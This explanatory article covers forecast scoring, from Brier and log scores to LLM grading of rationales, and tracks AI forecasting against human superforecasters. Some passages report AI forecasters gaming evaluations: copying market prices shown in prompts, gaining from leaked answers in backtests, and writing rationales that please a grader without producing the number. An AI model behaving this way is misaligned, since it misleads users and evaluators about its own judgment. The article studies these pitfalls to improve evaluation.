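# Grading forecasts on their reasoning as well as their outcomes

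## Forecasts, rationales and the two ways of grading them

In forecasting research, a forecast is a probability that a person or a computer system attaches to a future event. There are two ways to grade one. An outcome score only compares the stated probability with what happened. A process score grades how the forecaster reached or explained the probability, regardless of what happened. Outcome scores are easy to compute, and meteorologists have used them for decades. Process scores were rare until recently, mostly because somebody had to read every explanation. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now do the reading, and they have also started to make and explain forecasts of their own.

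### From question to score

On 20 December 2013, a forecaster put the chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014 at 2%. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the forecast with its question and explanation. The question is resolvable, meaning that its writers specified in advance what would count as a Yes. Representatives of all six governments (the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia) had to meet at the same time, before the deadline, at an event that officials described as a resumption of the talks.

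The forecaster wrote a two-sentence rationale along with the number, saying that time was running out and that the United States kept insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, which Kim Jong Un had not yet shown he was willing to do. No meeting took place, so the answer was No.

The usual outcome score for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. Here it comes to

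(0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004,

which is close to perfect. Had the talks resumed, the same forecast would have scored (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, close to the worst possible. A more cautious forecaster at 20% would have scored 0.04 or 0.64. Some studies add up the squared differences for both answers, which doubles everything. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, do this, so that a forecast of 75% for something that happens scores 0.125 with them and 0.0625 on the scale above. On either scale the Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

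Calibration, by contrast, is a property of many forecasts taken together. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, so the single 2% forecast on Korea can't be judged for calibration. Calibration is also not enough for skill. Suppose a fifth of the questions in a tournament resolve Yes, and a forecaster who knows this answers 20% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. Her average Brier score would be 0.16, while someone who can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones will get much closer to zero.

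### The tournament behind much of the evidence

The Korean question comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, the research arm of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sponsored it. Intelligence analysts routinely make probability judgments, and the National Academy of Sciences had urged in a 2011 report that the accuracy of those judgments be tracked. IARPA responded with the tournament, in which five university-based research groups competed to find the best ways to elicit and combine people's forecasts.

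The Good Judgment Project, to which Mellers and colleagues belonged, won the tournament. They analysed more than 150,000 forecasts made by 743 people on 199 events over the first two seasons, and found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. If accuracy in forecasting world politics were luck, as some sceptics had supposed, there would be no skill for either kind of grading to measure. The project called its best performers superforecasters, and a company that grew out of it, Good Judgment, now sells their forecasts.

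ACE produced one of the largest collections of forecasts with rationales, so researchers keep using it. The archive is messy because forecasters could skip the rationale, and many of those who gave one picked a stock phrase from a menu. Karvetski and colleagues started with 424,764 rationales and found "Affirming prior forecast" more than 37,000 times. They kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, and dropped texts shorter than ten words. This left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words. The Korean rationale, at 33 words, is typical, and anyone who grades reasoning from ACE is mostly grading texts of about that length.

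The project also trained some of its forecasters, in sessions of under an hour, and by the third season the training had settled into a checklist with the name CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters cover general habits of forecasting:

- comparison classes (how often do events of this kind happen?)
- hunting for the right information
- adjusting the forecast as evidence changes
- mathematical and statistical models
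- post-mortems on past errors
- selective attention to where effort pays off

KNOW covers politics: key players and their incentives, norms and protocols, other perspectives, and wildcards, which are unlikely events that could make the forecast wrong. In the last season, forecasters also used the checklist as a rubric to rate other forecasters' rationales from one to five.

By this rubric, the Korean rationale is patchy. The forecaster covers the key players and what they want, but gives no comparison class. The six governments had not held a round of talks for about five years, which is probably the best single reason for a very low number. The text doesn't show whether the forecaster missed this or thought it too obvious to write down, but 2% was a good forecast either way.

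### How an AI system makes a forecast

An AI forecasting system follows roughly the same steps as a diligent person. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has published the instructions for the simple bots it runs to compare language models. Each bot first retrieves recent news about the question and has it summarised. It then gives the model the summary, the question with its background and resolution criteria, and today's date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. It then writes its rationale, with a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time, and gives the probability last. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, a longer text in which they work towards the answer before writing anything for the user. The trace may not agree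 with the rationale.

Stronger systems add stages. The company Cassi's system breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for each, filters the results for relevance and recency, and runs several models on what remains. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. Most winning bots in Metaculus's tournaments combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval*. These extra stages make it hard to identify "the reasoning behind the forecast". If the published number is an adjusted average of several runs, no single rationale produced it, and the accompanying text may be one run's account or a summary written at the end.

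The user sees none of this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will fall by half by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. It also provided 212 sources and an explanation that covered the number of viruses, the tight development timeline, doubtful public uptake and the difficulty of measuring colds. A competing system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts cannot be given Brier scores until 2040.

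### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The cleanest comparison comes from FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus pools each group into a team and scores the teams head to head, with zero for a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.03 points in the four comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

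A result this far from significance does not prove that the best bots equal the professionals. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The near-tie also holds only for the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, supports a similar conclusion, but with weaker evidence. An earlier post from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated to parity in November 2026. The institute announced likely parity in July. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the data no longer distinguish the top systems from superforecasters; for Cassi, in first place, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. But the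 institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on statistical adjustment to account for the time since, which it says becomes less reliable as time passes.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes that frozen baseline. It also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, which is not how they normally work, and that some systems may be repeating prediction-market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its objections are fair. They would carry more weight if ForecastBench were the only evidence. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but results from the later spring and summer rounds no longer support that argument.

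By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. Their performance on other kinds of question is less settled. The experts Alexander talked to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Causal questions ask whether one event would cause the other.

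### What "good reasoning" can mean

People who praise a forecaster's reasoning may have any of four properties in mind, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Reasoning is *sound* if the stated reasons, supposing they are true, support a probability near the one given. Eleven days and a deadlock over the agenda support a forecast of 2% for the Korean talks, but not one of 40%.

Reasoning is *well evidenced* if the reasons are true and the forecaster has looked for the facts that matter, including unwelcome ones. The Korean forecaster cites no source and leaves out the history of the talks, so the rationale is weaker by this standard.

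Reasoning is *faithful* if it produced the number. Karvetski and colleagues warn that forecasters leave out what is tacit or hard to put into words, and that some rationales are justifications after the fact. The Korean forecaster may have seen that others were at 2%, typed 2%, and then thought of two reasons, and the rationale would read the same as if the reasons had come first.

Reasoning is *persuasive* if a reader finds it convincing. Researchers who study AI explanations usually call this plausibility.

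An explanation can easily have some of these qualities without the others. If a system copies the market price and says so, its explanation is faithful and reasonably sound, since market prices are often good forecasts, but it will not impress a client who paid for independent judgment. The explanation about respiratory infections is fluent and backed by 212 sources, but a reader cannot tell from the page whether its four considerations affected the probability. Finding out requires experiments on the system, such as removing a consideration to see whether the probability changes. A careful reader can judge soundness from the text and evidence by following up the sources. Readers notice persuasiveness without effort, which is a problem for any grader, human or machine, who is supposed to be grading one of the other three qualities.

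### Should the reasoning count?

For now, "good reasoning" means reasoning that is sound and well supported by evidence. Two forecasters could both say 2% on the Korean question, one with good reasons and one without.

| | The talks do not resume | The talks resume |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning:** years without a round of talks, and no meeting in anyone's calendar | Brier score 0.0004, and deserved | Brier score 0.9604. If 2% was right, about one forecast in fifty should end like this |
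| **Bad reasoning:** "Kim never negotiates with anybody" | Brier score 0.0004, by luck | Brier score 0.9604, and deserved |

The two rows hold the same numbers. An outcome score depends only on the probability and the outcome, so these forecasters get the same score on a single question, whatever happens. Their scores should differ over many questions, because someone who reasons like the forecaster in the bottom row will eventually give 2% to events that are not unlikely. Telling the two apart this way takes more questions than most people expect.

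There is a reasonable case for grading forecasts on outcomes alone. Users act on the probability, so it is hard to see why a forecaster who has been accurate on five hundred questions should be marked down for explaining herself badly. Grading explanations also encourages forecasters to work on their explanations rather than their accuracy. But where outcomes are plentiful and arrive quickly, the weakness of grading on outcomes alone seems to be that it treats forecasters who copy others the same as those who think for themselves.

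A copied forecast earns the same Brier score as an original one. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and did as well as the market. According to its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An investor who can already see the market price learns nothing from such a forecast, but the score alone would not have shown that the system relied on market prices.

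Outcomes can also come too late, as with the infections in 2040, or not at all. Nobody will observe what the economy would have done if the other party had won an election, so a causal forecast about it has no outcome to score. Some users also want the reasons themselves. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that a bare probability is of little use to people with decisions to make, who need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so.

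Whether reasoning should count in the grade depends on what the grade is for. Someone choosing the most accurate forecaster from a long track record may not need a process score, but someone who has to make a decision by tomorrow using a single forecast and no track record has little else to go on. The hardest case is training people or AI systems, because the forecaster learns what reasoning the grader likes and may learn to write it down without using it to forecast.

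## Scoring outcomes: what it rewards and what it misses

The proof that the Brier score is proper takes only a few lines. Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and her score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². On average she can expect

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls the first term "irreducible randomness". It depends only on the event, so it is the same for everyone who answers the question. The second term depends on the forecaster's answer too, and it is zero only when q equals p. She doesn't know p, but if she does the same calculation with her belief in its place, she will expect a worse score from reporting any other number.

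Some plausible scoring rules fail to reward honest probabilities. Suppose a tournament penalized forecasters by the distance between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty. Counting how often a forecaster lands on the right side of 50% is no better, because 51% and 99% get the same credit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept that count as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

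The Brier score, where lower is better, squares errors, so small ones add little to it. Being off by ten percentage points from the true probability adds 0.01 on average, whatever that probability is. Disagreements about rare events hardly affect the score. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by less than 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. Someone with no special knowledge of the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips gets a better average, about 0.1.

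The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes errors at extreme probabilities much more heavily. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a forecaster who calls something impossible scores minus infinity if it happens.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Over many questions, an average Brier score splits into three parts. Put the forecasts into bins, with all the 10% forecasts in one bin, all the 70% forecasts in another, and so on. Then

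average Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all questions that resolve Yes. Resolution is the average squared distance between f and the share of Yes answers in each bin, so it is large when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the probability stated in each bin and the share of Yes answers there. Both averages weight each bin by the number of questions in it.

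Suppose the earlier forecaster, who says 20% every time, answers 100 questions, of which 20 resolve Yes. A second forecaster gives 70% to 20 of those questions, 12 of which resolve Yes, and 10% to the other 80, 8 of which do.

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 20%** | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| **70% or 10%** | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

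The second forecaster is overconfident, since her 70% events happened only 60% of the time, but she is well ahead overall. Grading on calibration alone would favor the first. Paleka and colleagues give a starker example. In a conclave with 100 cardinals, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, while one who gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% looks badly calibrated even if one of the five wins.

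Calibration is easier to fix than resolution. If a forecaster's 70% events keep happening 60% of the time, she can start saying 60%, and a few lines of code can make the same correction for an AI system. Improving resolution requires information about the particular events. A leaked answer or a copied market price improves resolution just as research does, so you can't tell from the score where the information came from.

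Uncertainty depends on the questions, so average scores from different tournaments aren't directly comparable. For rain forecasts, uncertainty is 0.25 in a place where it rains every other day and 0.09 in a place where it rains one day in ten. ForecastBench has this problem because its entrants answer different questions. To adjust for it on questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from each forecaster's.

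### How many questions it takes

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. Forecaster A says 0.7 and forecaster B says 0.8, so A is exactly right and B is a little overconfident.

| | The event happens (70%) | It does not (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says 0.7** | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| **B says 0.8** | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and forecaster A says 70% while forecaster B says 80%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, B scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. A's score is better on average, but only by 0.01. After ten such questions B is still ahead about 38% of the time, and after a hundred about 11%.

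How many questions would settle the matter depends on how much the gap varies as well as on its size. B's score minus A's is −0.05 if the event happens and +0.15 if it doesn't, which gives a variance of 0.0084. (MacKay has a general formula for two forecasts q and q′ of the same event, 4p(1 − p)(q′ − q)², which gives the same figure.) *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the sample-size calculation for comparing two AI models. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the usual version comes to

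(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0084 / 0.01² ≈ 660 questions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Larger errors take far fewer questions to detect. If B had said 0.9, about 165 questions would be enough, but if B had said 0.75, it would take more than 2,600.

Real forecasters aren't wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time, so the figure of 660 will vary. Simulations with less regular errors are not much more encouraging. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes one in which a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, competes with imitators whose forecasts contain random noise. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time. The noisiest imitator won about 8% of 50-question tournaments, and one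 with half as much noise won about 24%. These results assume that the questions are independent. In practice, one election can decide a dozen of them, so the grader has fewer independent tests than questions.

A large field makes it even harder to find the best forecaster. Aldous simulated 300 contestants on 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from almost nothing to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while someone in the large group just behind them always got lucky and scored better. This result depends on having some near-perfect contestants. When Aldous gave even the best ones sizeable errors, better forecasters won more often, though still less reliably than one might guess.

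A winner-takes-all prize also means that reporting honest probabilities is no longer always the best strategy, even under a proper scoring rule. A contestant in second place with three questions left should gamble, while the leader should be cautious. In a 2010 World Cup tournament at the University of York, MacKay was leading with a few matches to go and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. MacKay won by 0.002 over a head of department who had submitted bookmakers' odds throughout. Paleka and colleagues worry about AI leaderboards for the same reason. Suppose a system treats an evenly balanced election as already decided and answers every related question to match. Half the time it will do very badly, but it has a better chance of finishing first than a system that reports its real uncertainty. The researchers don't claim that current systems do this on purpose, but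 a leaderboard with enough entrants will still favour those that happen to be overconfident in the right direction.

Track records are still useful because skill persists, as the Good Judgment Project found and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* also reports. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. That seems a sensible use of a noisy score, because the group should be far better than average even though some of its members will have been lucky, and the organiser doesn't need to know who in it is best.

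### When the system already knows the answer

AI developers rarely want to wait six to nine months for questions to resolve, so they usually run a backtest. They take questions that have already resolved, tell the system to forecast as of some earlier date, and score it at once, though it is difficult to keep the answers from the system.

A system can sometimes infer the answer to a backtest question from the question alone. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have by 2025 is No, and a system that knows it is in a backtest can work this out. Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing test sets and found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set were about events that had resolved early and so needed no forecasting. In another, at least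 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

Search is a bigger problem. Most systems look up news before they forecast, and developers rely on the search engine's date filter to keep later pages out. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with about a hundred pages for each. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

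Many of these are old pages with later updates, such as a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and listed launches through 2023. Other old articles have sidebars with newer links. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2016 article with a sidebar link to news of a December 2023 launch. A page can also leak the answer by omission. If a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it is almost certain that there was none by 2024.

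To see how much this matters, El Lahib and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 whose answers the search had turned up. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as without any search (0.244) and barely better than saying 50% every time (0.25). With only the pages that leaked strongly, it was 0.108. The usual improvement may well be smaller, because an ordinary backtest would mix a few leaky pages with dozens of clean ones. The same model also both labelled the leaks and made the forecasts. Still, the gap of 0.134 is much larger than the 0.01 between A and B.

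The model may also remember the outcome from its training data, and even a vague memory can improve its score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as moving the honest forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome. This multiplies the error by (1 − w) and the Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose the honest forecast for an event that happened is 40%, which scores 0.36. A faint memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, giving three quarters of the improvement that a perfect memory would.

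Developers commonly check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie argue that this comparison can't separate leakage from recency, because a model legitimately knows more about the world around its cutoff than about the world a year later. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so no outcome could be in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would normally read as a sign of leakage.

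Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of scoring data can fix this without some outside reference. One option is to use a second model whose cutoff is too early for it to have been trained on the answers. Another is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, which assumes that legitimate knowledge fades gradually. With these methods, they found one clear sign of leakage among the frontier models they tested. They found no significant leakage at the tested boundaries in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged. A backtest can therefore be sound even when it fails the usual check, but a reader can't tell from the score alone.

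A written rationale can help detect leaked information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits a model's rationale into separate claims and works out when each piece of information became available. This can expose a claim that relies on later knowledge even if the probability itself looks normal. Presumably the method would miss a leaked fact that the model used but didn't mention. Metaculus, in its overview *AI forecasting in 2026*, is sceptical of papers that base claims of superforecaster-level accuracy on backtests, and that seems the right default for now.

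### Copying the market

Questions about the future avoid the leakage problem, since nobody can train a model on events that haven't happened. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) calls ForecastBench "hard to game" for this reason, but it also describes a shortcut that some models used. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and in the tournament version the prompts for these questions include the market price or crowd forecast, usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due. The forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the highest-ranked AI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those figures. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact number it had been given.

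It would be odd to call this cheating, since some of ForecastBench's superforecasters also cite the prices in their rationales.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying market prices. ForecastBench's accuracy index runs to 100, and always answering 50% earns 50. In August 2026, a forecaster who submitted every price shown in the prompt unchanged would have scored 70.93 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, each roughly five points higher. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below the copier's 70.93.

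ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The price helped the models far more than any other information they had, and they would have scored even higher by submitting the price itself as their forecast.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is a little harsh on the entries because, by the method Dominus describes, it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more recent than the price in the prompt. Even a forecaster who copied the prompt's price exactly would do slightly worse. Cassi and the superforecasters deserve more credit for the same reason. Both beat the more recent price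 on an uncorrected test, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. As Dominus acknowledges, a forecast that resembles the price wasn't necessarily copied from it, since two good forecasters will often agree.

Copying is easier to correct for than leakage. Paleka and colleagues suggest that benchmarks openly give a system the human crowd's forecasts and measure its edge over them. Another test is whether combining the system's forecast with the market price makes the price more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, found that the system was slightly less accurate than the market on a set of difficult questions, but that the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. A system that only copied the price could not pass this test, because averaging a price with itself changes nothing. However,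 both corrections need a market to compare with. Someone who wants a forecast on a question that no market covers learns very little from a score that a system earned when it could see the market price.

### Questions that never resolve usefully

Atanasov and Himmelstein note that their method for finding good forecasters doesn't suit tournaments whose questions take many years to resolve. Those questions do eventually get an outcome, but conditional questions often never do. A forecast of what the stock market will do if the Democrats win the next election can't be scored if they lose. If conditions of this kind come true one time in ten, a grader who needs 660 results has to ask 6,600 questions. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund the bets when the condition fails. With so few scored forecasts, it is hard to know how far success on ordinary questions carries over to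 conditional ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around November 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Even when a conditional question resolves, it may not be the question the user cares about. In Alexander's example, a bad economy leads voters to choose the Democrats in 2026, and the economy is still bad in 2027. A forecaster who assigns a higher probability to a weak economy if Democrats win will score well, and a reader could easily take this as evidence that Democrats harm the economy. Grading that causal claim would require observing 2027 after both election results.

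The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test causal forecasts because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. They can also replay the same position many times to see the whole range of outcomes, which nobody can do with an election. Real politics is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment might at least show whether AI systems lose more accuracy on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

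Even a question with a clear deadline can be resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI system with web search decides the answers, and mention disputed resolutions on the betting platform Polymarket. They show that when such mistakes occur at a steady rate, forecasters can get a better log score by keeping their forecasts away from 0% and 100%, even when the true probability is that extreme. This is because a proper scoring rule only encourages honest forecasts of the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened.

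When there is no outcome to score, a grader can still check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another or evaluate the reasons given for them.

### Whether users need the number or the reasons

Some people think the reasoning behind a forecast is more valuable than the probability. Ben Landau-Taylor of Bismarck Analysis, a research firm, argued in 2024 that probability is no substitute for reasoning. Landau-Taylor thinks the conditions that make pooled forecasts useful are very far from being met for events such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of FutureSearch, extended the complaint to forecasting in general and called the missing explanations a "rationale-shaped hole".

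One of Schwarz's examples is a 2024 Google DeepMind paper on dangerous AI capabilities. The company hired professional forecasters to estimate when such capabilities would arrive. The paper gave their probabilities, some common themes and a few points of disagreement, but no complete argument, so a reader who disagreed with a number couldn't tell which part of the reasoning they disputed.

Schwarz wants forecasters to publish facts with sources, reasons that have held up in an argument with someone who disagrees, and above all models. He means fairly simple models, such as one that splits a bill's chance of becoming law into its chances in each committee and vote. A reader who thinks one of those chances is too high can change it and see how the answer changes, which isn't possible with prose.

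Schwarz also blames tournaments that grade only outcomes for leaving forecasters less time to reason. Organisers need a lot of questions to tell skill from luck, and a forecaster with 30 or 50 questions to answer can't spend ten hours on each. Schwarz describes spending half a day on a Supreme Court case that had looked easy, and improving his forecast hour after hour. In a tournament, that would usually be a poor use of time.

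Readers of Schwarz's post objected that rationales take a lot of work to produce, and that people happily rely on a weather forecast without seeing the model behind it. They also argued that people can use a bare number without trusting it, to see that opinion has shifted or that two people disagree and ought to talk. One commenter suspected that powerful decision-makers ask for rationales partly because they don't trust the forecasts. If so, AI-written rationales may not help, because a sceptic who used to think forecasters were making up numbers could decide instead that a language model was making up the reasons.

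Schwarz conceded that distrust is part of it, but said that senior people often glance at a calibration chart, accept it, and then ask how they should use the forecast. He added that Google DeepMind already had access to Metaculus forecasts and an internal prediction market on similar topics when it hired its forecasters. The example is a good one, though Schwarz has an interest in the answer because his company sells forecasts with explanations.

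Another commenter, who also worked for FutureSearch, pointed out that reasons matter even to someone who only wants the number. Suppose two advisers each put the chance that a terrorist leader is in a certain house at 70%. If they started from even odds and have independent evidence, the combined probability is about 84%. If they both relied on the same report, it is still 70%. Whoever combines the estimates therefore has to know what evidence each is based on.

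I.e., reasons can be worth having without being worth grading.

The best argument for grading outcomes alone is that it is hard to earn a good score through persuasive writing. A forecaster who wrote a brilliant essay on why the Korean talks were 98% likely to resume would have received the same 0.9604 as one who gave the same probability and wrote nothing. This matters more now that a language model can produce a fluent case for any probability in seconds, and anyone who grades the text has to resist being persuaded by it every time.

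Forecasters can get a good outcome score without good judgment, through luck, leakage or copying. But asking more questions reduces the role of luck, using live questions prevents leakage, and comparing forecasts with the market price exposes most copying. It is less clear how to keep persuasive writing from swaying a grader of reasoning. Adding a grade for reasoning might also undermine the Brier score's incentive to report honest probabilities, if forecasters could score higher overall by stating a number that is easier to defend than the one they believe.

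## Scoring the text of a rationale with a language model

One way to keep good writing from swaying a grade is to search each rationale for specific features and use past outcomes to learn which features correlate with accurate forecasts. The search doesn't require judging whether the argument is convincing. Researchers started with features a computer can count, such as words about the past. Language models can also look for features with no fixed vocabulary, such as oversimplification.

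### Earlier methods: counting words

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and compared the rationales of the 500 most accurate with those of the 500 least accurate. The better forecasters wrote almost 50% more. They used more numbers and nouns, quoted outside sources more often, and wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. They also hedged more, typically with phrases like "it seems unlikely", while the weaker forecasters tended to write "it will be" or "will continue to". A classifier given only the text could tell strong forecasters from weak ones about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

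Hedging was related to accuracy differently at the level of single forecasts. Zong and colleagues also had earnings forecasts from 19 financial analysts, with the notes that explained them, and compared each analyst's better forecasts with their worse ones. The better forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements. The researchers suggest that good forecasters are less sure in general, but that any forecaster is more likely to be right when she feels sure. If so, hedging can be a sign of a good forecaster even though her hedged forecasts are less likely to be right than her confident ones.

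Two years later, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tried to detect ways of reasoning as well as vocabulary. In one of their examples, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored, without using a comparison class. Another used one, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. For each of 100 questions, the researchers picked one rationale with a comparison class and one without, and trained a program to tell them apart by their words. The most useful words included "year", "last", "average" and "between".

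They also used existing software to measure dialectical complexity, which is high when a writer weighs considerations that pull in different directions, often using words like "however", and elaborative complexity, which is high when a writer gives many reasons for the same side, often using words like "moreover". Over four seasons of the ACE tournament, forecasters' average use of comparison classes correlated with their accuracy at .32, and their dialectical complexity at .28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the last season, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at .15, compared with .33 for the program's measure of comparison-class use in their text.

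The program still responds only to words. For example, "The last thing Kim wants this year is a meeting" contains two of the words it relies on but no comparison class. Length is also a problem, because in another tournament the researchers analysed, forecasters who wrote more got much higher scores for both comparison classes and complexity.

### How the EQM method works

The Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) that Karvetski and colleagues introduced in 2026 replace word lists with sixty plain-English descriptions, which the researchers call patterns. Before scoring the full data set, they predicted whether each pattern would be associated with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. For example, they predicted better accuracy for Statistical Reasoning, which means that the forecaster uses past cases or data, and worse accuracy for Simplification Bias, which means reducing a complex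 situation to a simple one.

Some of the predictions are less obvious. The researchers expected forecasters who take a source at face value to do better, because some information should be better than none. They expected causal reasoning to make no difference, because people find it easy whether or not it leads them to the right answer.

The language model, GPT-4o in the main analysis, receives the question, the resolution criteria, the date, the probability and the rationale, along with all sixty pattern descriptions. For each pattern, it returns 0 if the rationale shows no evidence of it, 1 if the evidence is partial or mixed, and 2 if the evidence is clear. Scoring all 55,463 ACE rationales cost about $400.

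To compare these scores with accuracy, the researchers needed a measure that didn't penalize people for answering hard questions. For a single forecast, they subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from that of the local crowd, whose forecast was the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts. If the crowd had been at 10% on the Korean talks, the forecaster at 2% would have scored 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096. A positive score means she beat the crowd. Copying the crowd's forecast scores exactly zero, which is better than the average forecast in the data, at −0.04. To score a forecaster, they averaged a similar measure over a season and included only people with at least ten questions.

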